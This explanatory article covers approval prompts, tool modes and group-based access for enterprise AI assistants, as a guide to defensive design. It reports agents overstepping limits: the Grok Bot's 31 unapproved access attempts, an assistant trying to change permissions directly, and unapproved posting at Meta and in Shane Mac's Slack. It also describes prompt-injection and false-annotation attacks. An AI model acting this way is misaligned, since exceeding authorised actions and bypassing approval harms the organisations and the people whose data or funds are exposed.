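# Approval prompts and group-based tool access in enterprise AI assistants

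## How an enterprise assistant uses tools, and where each control acts

An enterprise AI assistant is a program, built on a language model, that a company gives its staff for daily work. Besides answering questions, it can use tools to search the company's files, send e-mail and change business records. A tool is a named operation, such as "send e-mail", that the assistant can ask other software to perform. A tool call is one request to run a tool with particular arguments, such as a recipient and a message. According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), a model without tools can only suggest a list of steps for the user to carry out one by one.

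Tools also make mistakes more harmful. A wrong answer does no damage until somebody acts on it, but a wrong tool call can do damage immediately, for example by sending an e-mail. Companies therefore limit tool calls with two controls. Tool visibility determines whether the assistant has a tool when it works for a given employee. The approval step pauses a proposed tool call until a person allows or rejects it.

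A hypothetical company has 400 employees. All of them belong to a group called Everyone, and some also belong to Sales, Purchasing or Finance. The company's assistant has eight tools, which act on five services.

| Tool | Service it acts on | What a call specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Search files | Document store | Search words |
| Read e-mail | Mail system | A message or a search |
| Send e-mail | Mail system | Recipient, subject, text |
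| Open support ticket | Help desk | Title, description of the problem |
| Update customer record | Customer database | Customer, field, new value |
| Delete customer record | Customer database | Customer |
| Change supplier bank details | Accounting system | Supplier, new account number |
| Issue payment | Accounting system | Payee, amount |

### One request from start to finish

Dana works in Sales. She types: "Find the delivery terms we agreed with Alder Foods and send them to their buyer."

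1. Her request reaches the assistant's software, which knows from her sign-in who she is and which groups she belongs to.
2. The software puts together the list of tools that Dana's assistant may use and passes it to the model along with her request. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a statement of the arguments that the tool needs. Suppose that Dana's list includes "search files" and "send e-mail" but not "issue payment".
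3. The model picks "search files" and writes out a call with the words "Alder Foods delivery terms". At this point the call is only text in a fixed format, and nothing has yet happened in the document store.
4. The software looks up the tool's mode, which is the rule for running it: allow (it runs without asking), ask (it needs approval) or block (it cannot run). "Search files" is on allow, so the search runs, and the document store returns the files that Dana has the right to open.
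5. The result goes back to the model as more text to work from. The model then proposes a second call, "send e-mail", with the buyer's address and a message. This tool is on ask, so the software stops and shows Dana the recipient and the text. If she allows the call, the mail system sends the message and the model receives a confirmation. If she rejects it, no e-mail leaves the company.

Visibility determines which tools are on the list before the model chooses one, while approval applies to a finished proposal, when Dana can read the recipient and the wording. This difference in timing explains most of what each control is good for. Visibility requires no attention from Dana, but it can't distinguish between messages, because "send e-mail" is either on her list or missing from it. An approval step lets her judge the particular message, but it interrupts her for every such call, and people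 who answer many similar prompts tend to read them less carefully (approval fatigue).

OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) makes the same distinction for ChatGPT. Permission controls determine what a user's assistant can do with a connected service, while what OpenAI calls privacy controls govern how ChatGPT may use those capabilities during a conversation. Under the privacy controls, an administrator can require confirmation before every read and write, before writes only, or only before important or sensitive actions, and can also allow broader use. The whitepaper also states without qualification that ChatGPT requires confirmation for external writes, which is hard to reconcile with the looser settings. An administrator who wants to know whether a particular write will wait for a person's approval therefore has to check the workspace's configuration.

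Software can also check a call's arguments without involving a person. For example, OpenAI lets administrators restrict the recipient field of an e-mail tool to approved domains, so a call with any other address fails.

### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

A connector, which OpenAI calls an "app", links the assistant to one outside service and usually offers several tools. The hypothetical company's accounting connector includes both "change supplier bank details" and "issue payment", so enabling the whole connector for someone gives that person's assistant both tools.

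Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for describing tools to an AI application and running them. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to Granados. In its July 2026 release post, Model Context Protocol (2026) put monthly downloads of its main development kits at close to half a billion, though this is not a count of companies or users.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies the exchange that Dana's request followed. The assistant's side (the client) asks a server for its tools, and the server returns their names, descriptions and required arguments. Once the model has selected a tool, the client sends the call and the server returns a result. The server may vary its list according to the caller's authorisation, so a company can control visibility at the server as well as in the assistant.

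The MCP standard requires access controls but only recommends human approval. Servers *must* validate tool inputs and enforce access controls, while a human who can deny tool calls *should* always be present. In technical standards, "should" marks a strong recommendation rather than a requirement, so a product can comply with MCP without an approval step, and an assessor can't infer from "supports MCP" that anyone approves the assistant's calls.

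Under the July 2026 version, a server can also ask for the user's approval by answering a call with a request for more input. The client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. In the Model Context Protocol release post, the head of product at Supabase, a database company, gives two uses for this: confirming the cost of a new project before creating it, and confirming a query that would delete data.

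### Groups, roles and the rights underneath

A group is a named set of employees. Companies often copy their groups from the staff directory, the central record of each employee's department. When Dana moves from Sales to Purchasing, one change in the directory can then change which tools she can use. In OpenAI's product, an administrator can manage role membership by hand or connect the company's identity system, which passes on such changes automatically.

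A role is a named set of permissions that determines what an employee's assistant may do. Employees usually receive a role through their groups, which record where they work. Dana belongs to both Everyone and Sales, so she may hold two roles, and the product then needs a rule for combining them.

Source permissions are the access rights that the connected service itself enforces, whatever the assistant's settings. If Dana cannot open the salary folder, an assistant that signs in to the document store as Dana cannot open it either. The protection weakens when a connector signs in with a more powerful account, because the service then applies that account's rights. OpenAI's centrally managed "sync" connectors, which build a search index of company files, use privileged credentials. To compensate, the platform copies each file's permissions from the source and refreshes them hourly, so the copy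 may not yet reflect a recent change.

Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should have only the access that the task requires. For the hypothetical company, it is a reason to keep "issue payment" away from employees who never pay anyone. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala proposes much narrower limits than groups and roles can set. He would give an agent permission for one named action on one named resource, which would expire if unused.

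### Four reasons why a call may be wrong

**The assistant misunderstands.** Dana says "their buyer", but Alder Foods has two buyers, and the draft goes to the wrong one. Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, retells a case from Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company. Mac had set up a personal agent to report on his bank accounts to a private group chat named "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, the agent instead posted his balance, savings and largest expenses in a company Slack channel named "Exec-team".

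Approval suits this kind of error well because the person who made the request knows what they meant, but the prompt must show the destination clearly enough for them to notice it is wrong. Limiting which tools each agent could see would also have helped Mac. He had connected his work Slack to one agent, and all his agents shared the same connections, so the agent that handled his bank data could post to his colleagues, though it had no need to.

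An assistant can do more than the employee asked. Vuppala's team was testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant tried to change the permissions directly instead of filing the request it was supposed to file.

A larger example comes from NewCore, a security company, as reported in Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data*. Over five days, two agents of xAI's Grok Bot tried 31 times to reach work services, including Gmail, Slack and GitHub, without their owners' approval. One employee had declined the bot's offers of recurring tasks four times in one afternoon, and the attempts resumed the next morning. NewCore sends its employees' agent requests through a gateway that prompts the user to approve each one and rejects any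 left unanswered for three minutes. The gateway stopped all 31 attempts. NewCore has an interest in showing that its own gateway works, but xAI confirmed to NewCore that the requests came from its product and attributed them to a background check-in feature.

An approval step can stop an unrequested call because the employee can see that they never asked for it. The three-minute rule also matters here because some of the attempts came while the owners' laptops were off and nobody was there to say no. Visibility limits how far an overeager assistant can go, but only if the service behind the tool rejects calls that bypass the list. In the design Vuppala recommends, the agent's credentials let it check access but never change it, so a direct attempt fails.

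Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or tool result that the assistant mistakes for an instruction. Suppose Dana asks for a summary of her unread e-mail, and a message from a stranger contains an order to forward the price list to an outside address. Source permissions do little to prevent this, because Dana is allowed to read the price list and send e-mail. The approval step lets her stop the call if she notices the odd recipient, but an attacker can try to make the call look routine. Limiting which tools are visible to the assistant does not depend on her noticing. If "issue payment" is missing from her assistant's list, and the accounting system refuses calls that her assistant has no authority to make, no e-mail can cause the assistant to make a payment. The tools that remain on the list can still be misused.

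**The employee asks for something they are not allowed to do.** The assistant may understand the request and carry it out exactly. For example, Dana asks it to delete a customer's record, perhaps without knowing that company policy forbids it. Asking Dana to approve the call achieves almost nothing, because she has just requested the deletion. The controls that help are visibility, source permissions, and approval by a different person.

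Vuppala illustrates this with a hypothetical employee, Emily, who wants to see a dashboard. Her assistant may request access, but the application refuses if the assistant tries to grant it. A designated approver decides, and a separate service then makes the change after checking that Emily is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. A company loses this protection if it lets the assistant use a shared administrator account. The application then accepts changes it would have refused from Emily, and its log shows the shared account instead of her name. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a trusted program uses its privileges for someone not entitled to them.

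### An incident at Meta

In March 2026, an unapproved action by an AI agent at Meta led to the exposure of sensitive company and user data to employees who weren't authorised to see it. The Information reported, from internal communications and an incident report, that a software engineer had used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and that the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that another employee acted on the advice, which was partly inaccurate, and that for almost two hours engineers could access large amounts of data they had no permission to view. Meta classed the incident as SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale. A spokesperson confirmed the incident, said that nobody had mishandled user data, and stressed that the agent had only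 answered a question, under a notice identifying it as a bot. By Meta's account, an engineer made the damaging change and should have checked further first. An approval step would have shown the first engineer the answer before it was posted, although we can't know whether that engineer would have caught the error. An administrator could also easily have classed posting to an internal forum as harmless.

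## Sorting tools by what they can do and how easily it is undone

A single connector can contain tools that need different modes. The hypothetical company's mail connector both reads and sends messages, and its customer database connector can correct a phone number or delete a customer's record. An administrator who gives a whole connector one mode must either interrupt people for harmless lookups or let deletions run without approval. Sorting therefore starts with a list of tools, each with its own default mode (allow, ask or block). The default applies unless someone chooses another mode for a particular group.

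### Listing the tools

A company usually has many more tools to sort than connectors. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) counted 2,766 tools on 195 randomly sampled MCP servers. The median server had eight tools and the largest had 300. The average was about 14, so a company with ten connectors could easily have more than a hundred tools.

For each tool, the administrator needs to know the service it acts on, the account it signs in with and the arguments it accepts, because the arguments limit the worst thing a call can do. "Open support ticket" takes only a title and a description, so it can do little except open tickets, while a tool that runs any command on a computer can do almost anything. The administrator should classify each tool by its worst possible call, even if most calls are harmless. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) applies this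 rule, defining a tool as destructive if even one possible call could permanently erase or overwrite data, send a message, transfer money or execute any command it receives.

The same operation can also appear twice. GitLab, which sells a software development platform, found 20 operations that its assistant could reach both as built-in tools and through GitLab's own MCP server. An administrator who blocked the built-in tool for reading comments on a work item left the MCP route open. GitLab wrote a fix that applies one rule to both routes, but left it off by default.

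Some tools on the list should be removed. The security organisation OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for the weakness that lets an assistant do damage when its model goes wrong, and lists three causes: too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes an assistant that summarises a person's incoming e-mail through a plugin that can also send messages. A malicious e-mail tricks the assistant into searching the mailbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker.

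- The sending function is excess functionality, since summarising doesn't need it. A plugin that only reads mail would remove it.
- The plugin's right to send from the account is excess permission. Signing in to the mail service with read-only access would remove that right even if the plugin kept its sending function.
- Sending without review is excess autonomy. Requiring the user to check each message and press "send" would correct it.

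A default mode of "ask" reduces only the assistant's autonomy. Before choosing modes, an administrator should therefore remove the tools that nobody needs, including those left over from a trial, and check which account each remaining tool uses. This problem, which OWASP calls excessive agency, rose from sixth to third place in its 2026 list of risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

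### Sorting by type of operation

GitLab sorts its assistant's tools by type of operation. Read tools only retrieve or display information, write tools create or modify something, and delete tools delete or irreversibly remove something. The default matrix in GitLab's *Agent tool governance* allows reads and requires approval for writes and deletes. Administrators can change this setting for each tool. GitLab's *UX Proposal*, an earlier design, would have blocked delete tools by default.

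A tool's type is easy to determine. Two administrators who know what a tool does will usually agree on whether it reads, writes or deletes, even if they know little about the company's data.

GitLab's documentation contradicts itself about the default for tools that nobody has configured. In June 2026 it gave the matrix above but also stated that a tool with no rule at any level defaults to Always Allow. A July copy of GitLab's *Agent tool governance* still had both statements. The second statement described a real fault. GitLab's *Remove tool approval settings check, default to ask*, a developer's description of a software change, reports that write and delete tools ran without approval in groups that had set no rules, and that GitLab's own security reviewers flagged this. With the change, only reads of GitLab data run without approval by default.

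A customer that runs its own copy of GitLab may have a version that predates the change. The administrator can check by opening the tool management page for a group with no rules and looking at the mode beside a write tool and a delete tool. Setting the modes explicitly avoids relying on the default, but according to the July documentation, GitLab does not enforce these rules for automated workflows on its build machines (CI/CD runners).

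### Sorting by reversibility and impact

The alternative is to consider what happens if a tool call is wrong. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, classify actions by whether someone can undo them and by how much damage a mistake would do. Software first blocks actions covered by deny rules, then runs those covered by allow rules, and sends everything else to a person. This is a design pattern, not an experimental result. According to Huang and Zhou, the main difficulty is deciding how finely to divide the classes, because coarse classes stop safe actions and very fine ones are hard to maintain.

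OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* gives similar criteria: an action may need a closer check if it can affect another service, can reveal sensitive data, or is hard to reverse. The examples range from making a purchase to creating or editing a file, so they cover nearly every write action. An administrator who wants fewer prompts for harmless edits will need a narrower test.

How easily an action can be undone also depends on the company's own systems. A wrong phone number in a customer record is easy to correct if the database keeps the old value, and perhaps impossible if it doesn't. The person sorting the tools has to ask whoever runs each service about this, which makes the method slower than sorting by type.

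### Four hard cases

A scheme based on type allows an assistant to read a payroll file because the action is only a read. Sorting by reversibility and impact is more cautious, because a salary can't be made private again once the wrong person has seen it. After the software change, GitLab's assistant departs from the company's simple scheme by asking before it reads files on a user's own computer, since those files may contain secrets.

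But neither scheme can handle the payroll case through the tool's mode, because the assistant opens the payroll file and the canteen menu with the same "search files" tool. Asking before every search would be excessive when only one folder needs protection. It is better to block the assistant's access to that folder. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes such restrictions for ChatGPT. In SharePoint, Microsoft's document service, an administrator can exclude files that carry chosen sensitivity labels. In Google Drive, the equivalent control works on whole shared drives and can't exclude a single folder.

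An e-mail draft is a new item in the mailbox, so it counts as a write and needs approval under GitLab's matrix. But nobody else sees the draft and Dana can delete it in a second, so judging by consequences, the assistant can write it without asking her. A company can therefore offer a tool that only writes drafts, so that Dana reads the message in her usual mail program and sends it herself.

Sharing a document outside the company changes one setting on it, so sorting tools into reads and writes puts sharing in the same class as correcting the document's title. An administrator who later allows all writes without approval, in order to reduce prompts, will also allow outside sharing. The user can withdraw the link but not a copy the recipient has already downloaded, so the sharing tool belongs among those with lasting effects.

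The hardest case is a read tool that sends data out in its queries. A public web search changes nothing on the websites it searches, but the search terms leave the company, and an injected instruction could make the assistant include Alder Foods' prices in them. The search tool still qualifies as read-only under OpenAI's rules for app developers, which permit that label for a tool that only retrieves or lists data and changes nothing outside ChatGPT. An administrator will notice the risk only by checking where the tool sends its arguments.

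Sorting tools by type therefore works well as a first pass, provided that someone then checks the exceptions. Reads that send their arguments outside the company need a stricter mode than other reads, and writes that stay private and are easy to undo can have a looser mode than other writes.

### ChatGPT's approval levels

ChatGPT offers four approval levels, and two of them correspond to the two ways of sorting.

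| Level | What runs without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing | ChatGPT asks before reads and changes |
| Allow read actions | Reads | ChatGPT asks before changes |
| Allow low-risk actions | Actions that ChatGPT treats as low-risk | ChatGPT may ask or refuse |
| Allow all actions | All actions the app supports | No further approval prompts |

"Allow read actions" sorts actions by type, so it lets a web search that leaks prices run without approval but requires approval for a private draft. "Allow low-risk actions" sorts them by consequences but leaves ChatGPT to judge each one. OpenAI warns that "Allow all actions" carries elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard company-wide menu, though an administrator may find it for an individual app.

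The level applies to the whole company or to a whole app, while the hypothetical company wants a mode for each tool. An administrator can get closer to that by switching off individual actions where the app permits it. In the mail app, "Allow read actions" gives the intended result, because the assistant can read mail without a prompt but needs approval to send it. In the customer database, the same level requires approval for updates, and switching off the delete action blocks deletions. But if the company wants the assistant to open help desk tickets without a prompt, it has to choose one of the two looser levels for the entire help desk app and check what else that level allows.

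### Tools that a connector adds later

A review covers only the tools that exist when it is done. Suppose the company connects its accounting system through a connector that can only look up invoices, and decides that no call needs approval. Six months later, the connector's vendor adds a "change supplier bank details" tool. If the new tool is enabled automatically and inherits the connector's approval level, the assistant can redirect the company's payments without anyone's approval, even though the administrator has changed nothing.

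For apps with the relevant control, ChatGPT offers three policies for new actions: enable all, enable only reads, or disable all. The first allows the accident described above. The second would stop the bank-details tool but allow a new search tool that sends its query to an outside company. Only disabling new actions preserves the review, though it means some work for the administrator whenever the supplier adds something useful. It doesn't affect actions that are already on, so an administrator who selects it late must still check the existing list.

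An existing tool can also change. For MCP servers that a company adds itself, OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes a "frozen" snapshot of the tools and inputs that an administrator approved. When the administrator refreshes the list, ChatGPT shows changes to existing tools next to the approved version and leaves new tools turned off. OpenAI does not notify administrators when an app needs another review, so someone has to schedule one. The snapshot also can't show changes to the server's code, so a supplier could start storing every query sent to "search invoices" without changing the tool's name, description or inputs.

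### What a server claims about its own tools

MCP lets a server attach labels, called annotations, to each tool. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four in a March post, which indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. If a server omits them, the assistant's software should assume that the tool makes destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat, and deals with outside parties.

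These labels could save an administrator much of the sorting, but each is only a claim by whoever runs the server. A malicious server can label a tool read-only and delete files when the assistant calls it, and MCP has no way to check the label against the code. A false label is most useful to an attacker where software uses it to skip approval. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* treats every tool as a write unless the server marks it read-only, so a false label removes the confirmation that a write would normally need. MCP therefore requires software to distrust labels unless they come from a trusted server. A label that makes a tool look more dangerous is safer to believe, since the worst outcome is an unnecessary prompt.

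A tool's label can mislead even when the developer is honest. MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, and sending an e-mail adds a message without destroying anything, so a well-meaning developer could mark "send e-mail" as non-destructive, and perhaps "issue payment" as well. A label on one tool also can't show the danger of a sequence of actions, such as reading private mail and then sending its contents to a stranger.

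Many tools have no useful label. In the random sample of 195 servers, 58.8% of tools had no annotations. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 98,291 tools in the official MCP registry and found that 65.8% had the field for whether a tool is destructive. Most of those tools were also marked read-only, which makes the field meaningless for them. Only 12.9% of all tools had a label that distinguished destructive changes from other changes.

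Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if applications followed MCP's cautious assumption and requested approval before using any tool not labelled as safe. They paired 269 destructive tools with 25 open-source applications. Under the applications' default settings, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. The cautious rule would cut that to 5.4%, and the remaining pairs involved destructive tools that their servers had labelled as safe. The rule would also produce many more unnecessary prompts. Among tools that had looked destructive but were not, the share of pairs requiring human approval would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. These figures count pairs of tools and applications rather than calls employees make, so a company can't use them to estimate how many prompts its staff would see.

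The cautious rule suits a connector that nobody has reviewed yet. GitLab's design proposal likewise requires approval for every tool on a newly connected outside server, because GitLab can't verify what those tools do. Once an administrator has checked a tool against the supplier's documentation and tried it on a dummy record, the company can use its own list instead of the label.

### Default modes for the eight tools

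The hypothetical company sorts its tools into four classes. An internal read returns information without sending data outside the company. A recoverable change is one that staff can easily reverse. An outward action sends something that the company can't retract, and a critical change can cause a serious loss that is hard to repair. The modes below assume that the company runs its own help desk, that the customer database keeps old values, and that the assistant can't access the payroll folder.

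Two tools in the same class can still need different modes. Help desk staff will notice a mistaken ticket because they have to answer it, whereas a wrong delivery address can sit in a customer record until a shipment goes astray. The two accounting tools differ because someone in Finance can check a payee and an amount against an invoice, but a new account number looks equally plausible whether it came from the supplier or from a fraudster.

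| Tool | Class | Default mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search files | Internal read | Allow | The document store returns only files that the employee may open. |
| Read e-mail | Internal read | Allow | Reading changes nothing, but a message may contain injected instructions, so "send e-mail" must stay on ask. |
| Send e-mail | Outward action | Ask | The company can't reliably recall a message, and the employee can check the recipient and text. |
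| Open support ticket | Recoverable change | Allow | Help desk staff see every ticket and can close a mistaken one. |
| Update customer record | Recoverable change | Ask | The old value is recoverable, but only if somebody notices the error. |
| Delete customer record | Critical change | Block | Deletions are rare, and an employee who requested one by mistake would probably approve it. |
| Change supplier bank details | Critical change | Block | An approver can't verify the account number from the prompt; someone must contact the supplier. |
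| Issue payment | Critical change | Ask | A second person in Finance can check the payee and amount against the invoice before the money leaves. |

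## Choosing which groups see a tool, and making the limit hold

The default modes apply to the whole company, but not every employee needs every tool. All 400 people at the hypothetical company search files and send e-mail, but only Finance pays suppliers. The administrator therefore decides which groups' assistants get each tool.

| Group | Tools that its members' assistants have |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Search files, read e-mail, send e-mail, open support ticket |
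| Sales | The tools for Everyone, plus update customer record |
| Purchasing | The tools for Everyone |
| Finance | The tools for Everyone, plus issue payment |

No group has "delete customer record" or "change supplier bank details", because both are blocked. Purchasing deals with suppliers every day and may well ask for the bank-details tool, but the reason for blocking it applies to Purchasing too.

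The table only shows what access is intended. Whether Dana's assistant can issue a payment depends on how the software handles the call and whose login the call uses.

### Hiding a tool, greying it out and refusing the call

The software can leave a tool off the list it sends to the model, show it to the employee as disabled (usually in grey on a settings page), or reject calls to it. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, combines all three. When an administrator blocks a whole connector for a role, the connector disappears from the employee's menu. When the administrator blocks one tool on a connector the employee can otherwise use, the tool stays on the settings page in grey, with a message to contact the administrator. In both cases, the software leaves the blocked tools off the model's list, and Anthropic's servers reject any call to them.

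The servers reject calls to a blocked tool whether or not the settings show it in grey. In Claude's mobile apps, a blocked tool may still look active in the settings, which can confuse employees but doesn't let them use it.

Leaving the tool off the model's list does more, because the model has only that list and the request to choose from, as *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) points out. A model that has never read the words "issue payment" will rarely propose one. It still can, for several reasons:

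- A tool call is only text, so a model can write one for a tool that is missing from its list. An injected instruction in an e-mail might contain the tool's exact name.
- Some assistants search for tools instead of receiving a fixed list. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) built a gateway with one function that searches a very large catalogue and another that takes a tool's name and arguments and runs it. If a company copied this design and filtered only the search results, the second function could still run a hidden tool.
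- The list may be out of date. If the software drew it up when Dana's session began, it still contains the tools she had then.
- Another program may be able to reach the same server without using the assistant's list at all.

A company that hides a tool also needs a way to refuse calls to it. Nue's *Tool Visibility* calls hiding "a discovery control, not a security boundary". Nue sells software for quotes and billing, and its gateway offers more than 200 tools. When an administrator hides one from a role, the tool disappears from the assistant's list and from tool search, and the gateway refuses direct calls to it. Nue's own systems then check the caller's permissions for every call that the gateway passes on.

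Nue also derives most of the list from those permissions. Users see a tool only if their role already has every right the tool needs. An administrator can hide further tools but can't force one to appear, because the assistant would then offer an action it couldn't carry out. A company that has already set up its billing roles therefore gets a sensible tool list for each role without configuring anything.

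When Nue's gateway briefly can't determine who may see which tools, it hides none of them. The permission check still stops people who lack the right to act, but some tools are normally hidden from people who do have that right, and nothing else keeps those people from using them. By contrast, if Anthropic's connector permissions fail to load, the employee sees an error and no blocked tool reaches the connected service. Administrators comparing products should ask whether each one exposes or blocks restricted tools when it can't determine permissions.

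Some products don't hide tools by role. According to Alation's *Identity and permissions*, every role can see published agents and their tools. The results a person gets depend on how the request was authenticated, the person's role and grants, and the account that runs the query. This can be secure if the account has the right limits.

### Glean's audience settings

Glean sells a workplace search engine and assistant, and its documentation is unusually detailed about where a group limit applies. According to *Manage tool access*, an administrator selects where a tool is available and then its audience, which can be everyone, a department, named people, a group defined in Glean or a group from the company's directory. The default is everyone.

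Suppose the company uses Glean and sets the audience for "issue payment" to Finance. In chat, Dana's assistant doesn't have the tool, and if she asks for it by name, Glean ignores the request. She can't select it in Agent Builder, where employees assemble agents for particular jobs. If she connects an outside program, such as ChatGPT or the code editor Cursor, to Glean's MCP server, that program won't receive the tool either. One setting on the server therefore covers every outside program that gets its tools through Glean. It also covers tools that Glean imports from another company's MCP server, such as the accounting supplier's.

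The accounting connector contains two tools that need different access settings. Glean's *Managing tool access* describes a window that sorts a connector's tools into reads and writes and gives each tool its own access menu. The menu offers all teammates, specific teammates or specific departments, so the company would choose the Finance department instead of the directory group. Each tool is set to "All teammates" by default, and a reset button returns every tool to that setting. An administrator who pressed it to undo a small mistake would give 400 people access to "issue payment".

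Companies that use Okta as their directory should test the audience setting before relying on it. *Manage tool access* lists Okta among the supported directories, but Glean's *Group-based permissions* says that Okta groups currently work only for assigning roles.

Glean recommends giving a tool to a few named people first, then to a department, and then to everyone. That order makes sense for a search tool, but "Issue payment" should not be extended beyond the department.

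### The exception for shared agents

As documented, Glean's audience setting doesn't apply when someone runs a shared agent, an assistant that one employee has set up for others to run, with chosen tools and instructions.

Omar, who works in Finance, builds an agent that looks up customer refunds and pays any that are overdue. He shares it with Sales. Dana is outside the audience for "issue payment", so her own chat never offers it, but she can still open Omar's agent and ask it to pay a refund. Glean will try to run the tool, and whether the payment goes through depends on the agent's credentials and the accounting system's permissions. If the payment needs approval and the prompt goes to Dana, she will be approving her own request.

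Glean intends for employees outside a tool's audience to be able to use it through a shared agent, and its instructions for checking a new restriction include running such an agent to confirm that this works. Finance can therefore offer Sales one narrow service without handing over the payment tool itself. But an administrator can't conclude from "Finance" in the audience field that only Finance can make payments.

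If a Glean agent signs in with a service credential, a login that belongs to no employee, an administrator also chooses an audience for that credential. According to Glean's *Agent identity*, this audience determines who can attach the credential to an agent or run agents that rely on it. Restricting the payment credential to Finance would therefore stop Dana, even though restricting the tool doesn't.

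The list of people Omar has shared the agent with is another setting, and Glean's *Share agents with identity provider groups* warns that it is separate from the permissions groups receive elsewhere in Glean. To find out who can make a payment, the administrator has to check the tool's audience, the credential's audience and the sharing list of every agent that uses the tool.

### Whose authority a call uses

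A connected service applies the rights of whichever account signs in. In the simplest case, a delegated login, Dana signs in at the service itself and permits the assistant to act for her, usually through OAuth, a standard for granting permission without revealing a password. The assistant receives a token, which the service accepts as proof of permission. Solace's *Secure User-Delegated Tool Access* lists the advantages: the service's records show who acted, each person keeps the access they already had, and an administrator can revoke one person's access without disrupting anyone else's.

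A shared service account uses one login for everybody. Glean's *Authentication* describes two options for tool developers. Under "OAuth User", each employee authorises the tool. Under "OAuth Admin", one person authorises it once, and Glean sends that authorisation with every permitted user's requests. The shared version is easier to set up, but the token doesn't identify which employee made a request to the connected service.

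An agent can also have its own identity. By default, a Glean agent acts as whoever runs it, so its changes look like that person's work and its access varies with the person. An executive's agent may inherit far more access than the job needs. With a service credential, the agent appears under its own name, for example as a separate bot in Slack, and has only the access that an administrator chose for it. It also keeps working at night when no employee's token is valid.

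| Login | Whose rights apply | Name in the service's records | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's delegated login | The employee's | The employee | The agent inherits everything the employee can do |
| Shared service account | The account's, for every user | The shared account | Users obtain more than their own rights allow |
| Agent's own identity | The agent's, for everyone who runs it | The agent | Users obtain more than their own rights allow |

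Giving the agent its own identity makes the records clearer, and Glean separately logs who started each run. But a separate identity doesn't prevent employees from getting more access through the agent than they have on their own.

### The confused deputy, step by step

The confused deputy problem can arise without an attacker or a software fault. Suppose the personnel office sets up an agent to answer questions about annual leave.

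1. An administrator gives the agent a service account that can read the whole personnel folder, because the leave rules are somewhere inside it.
2. Dana can't open the salary files in that folder. If she tries with her own login, the document store refuses.
3. She asks the agent what the head of Purchasing earns.
4. The agent searches the folder under the service account. The document store checks that account, finds that it may read the salary files, and returns the figure.
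5. The agent tells Dana.

The document store correctly checked the account that made the request, but that account wasn't Dana's. Credal, which sells a platform for company agents, rates such shared credentials as higher-risk than individual logins. It tells administrators to enable them only if they are confident the actions are safe, because anyone who can use the agent can act through the shared login, regardless of their own permissions.

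Yet companies sometimes want this effect. The product page for Glean's *Agent identity* advertises that a customer success manager with no access to the company's cloud logs can run an agent that reads them to sort out problems. The mechanism is the same as in Dana's case. The difference is whether the company would accept everyone who can run the agent receiving *anything* the agent can reach. It may accept that for a few technical logs, but not for a salary folder.

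Telling the agent to discuss only leave is a weak remedy, since Dana can rephrase her question until the model answers it. A much better remedy is to move the leave rules to their own folder and restrict the service account to that folder. If different employees should get different answers, as with "how many days do I have left?", the agent should use each employee's delegated login.

### Passing an employee's authority through several programs

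A delegated login is harder to preserve when a call passes through several programs. A payment request may go from the assistant to a gateway, then to the accounting connector, and finally to the accounting system. If each program passes on Omar's original token, all of them can do everything the token permits.

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), a 2020 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, addresses this. The gateway sends Omar's token to an authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, and requests a new one to use with the accounting system. It can request narrower permissions and include a second token to prove its own identity. The authorisation server issues the new token only if the company's rules allow it.

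The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the new token identifies only Omar, so the accounting system can't detect that a program is acting for him. In delegation, the token identifies both Omar and the program acting for him, so the accounting system could let Omar pay any invoice by hand but reject large payments that an assistant attempts in his name.

Token exchange provides the information needed for such a rule but doesn't enforce it. An accounting system that doesn't check the actor's name will treat both payments alike. An assessor who hears that a product supports token exchange should therefore ask what the receiving service does with the token, and whether the authorisation server ever grants broader rights than the employee has.

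### Workspace agents in ChatGPT

OpenAI calls the shared agents in ChatGPT "workspace agents". Its *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes two ways for the builder to connect each app. With an end-user account, everyone who runs the agent signs in as themselves. OpenAI's *Building workspace agents in ChatGPT to complete repeatable, end-to-end work* uses this option for a calendar, so the agent reads each person's own meetings. With an agent-owned account, everyone shares one connection and nobody has to sign in during the run.

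The builder also decides when the agent asks for approval. Write actions default to "Always ask", but for some apps the builder can switch them to "Never ask" or choose a setting for each action. OpenAI applies an administrator's approval levels only to ordinary chats, not to agents. A company could therefore require approval for every change made in chat and still have an agent that edits customer records without approval.

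Administrators keep some control over what builders can do. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) says that administrators determine which apps and actions are available in the workspace and can restrict an action's arguments for the whole company. For example, they might let agents read from SharePoint but not write to it. OpenAI's help page for administrators, however, says the builder chooses an agent's actions. Both can be true if the builder chooses from the actions the administrator has left on, but it would be wise to switch an action off and check that it also disappears from an existing agent.

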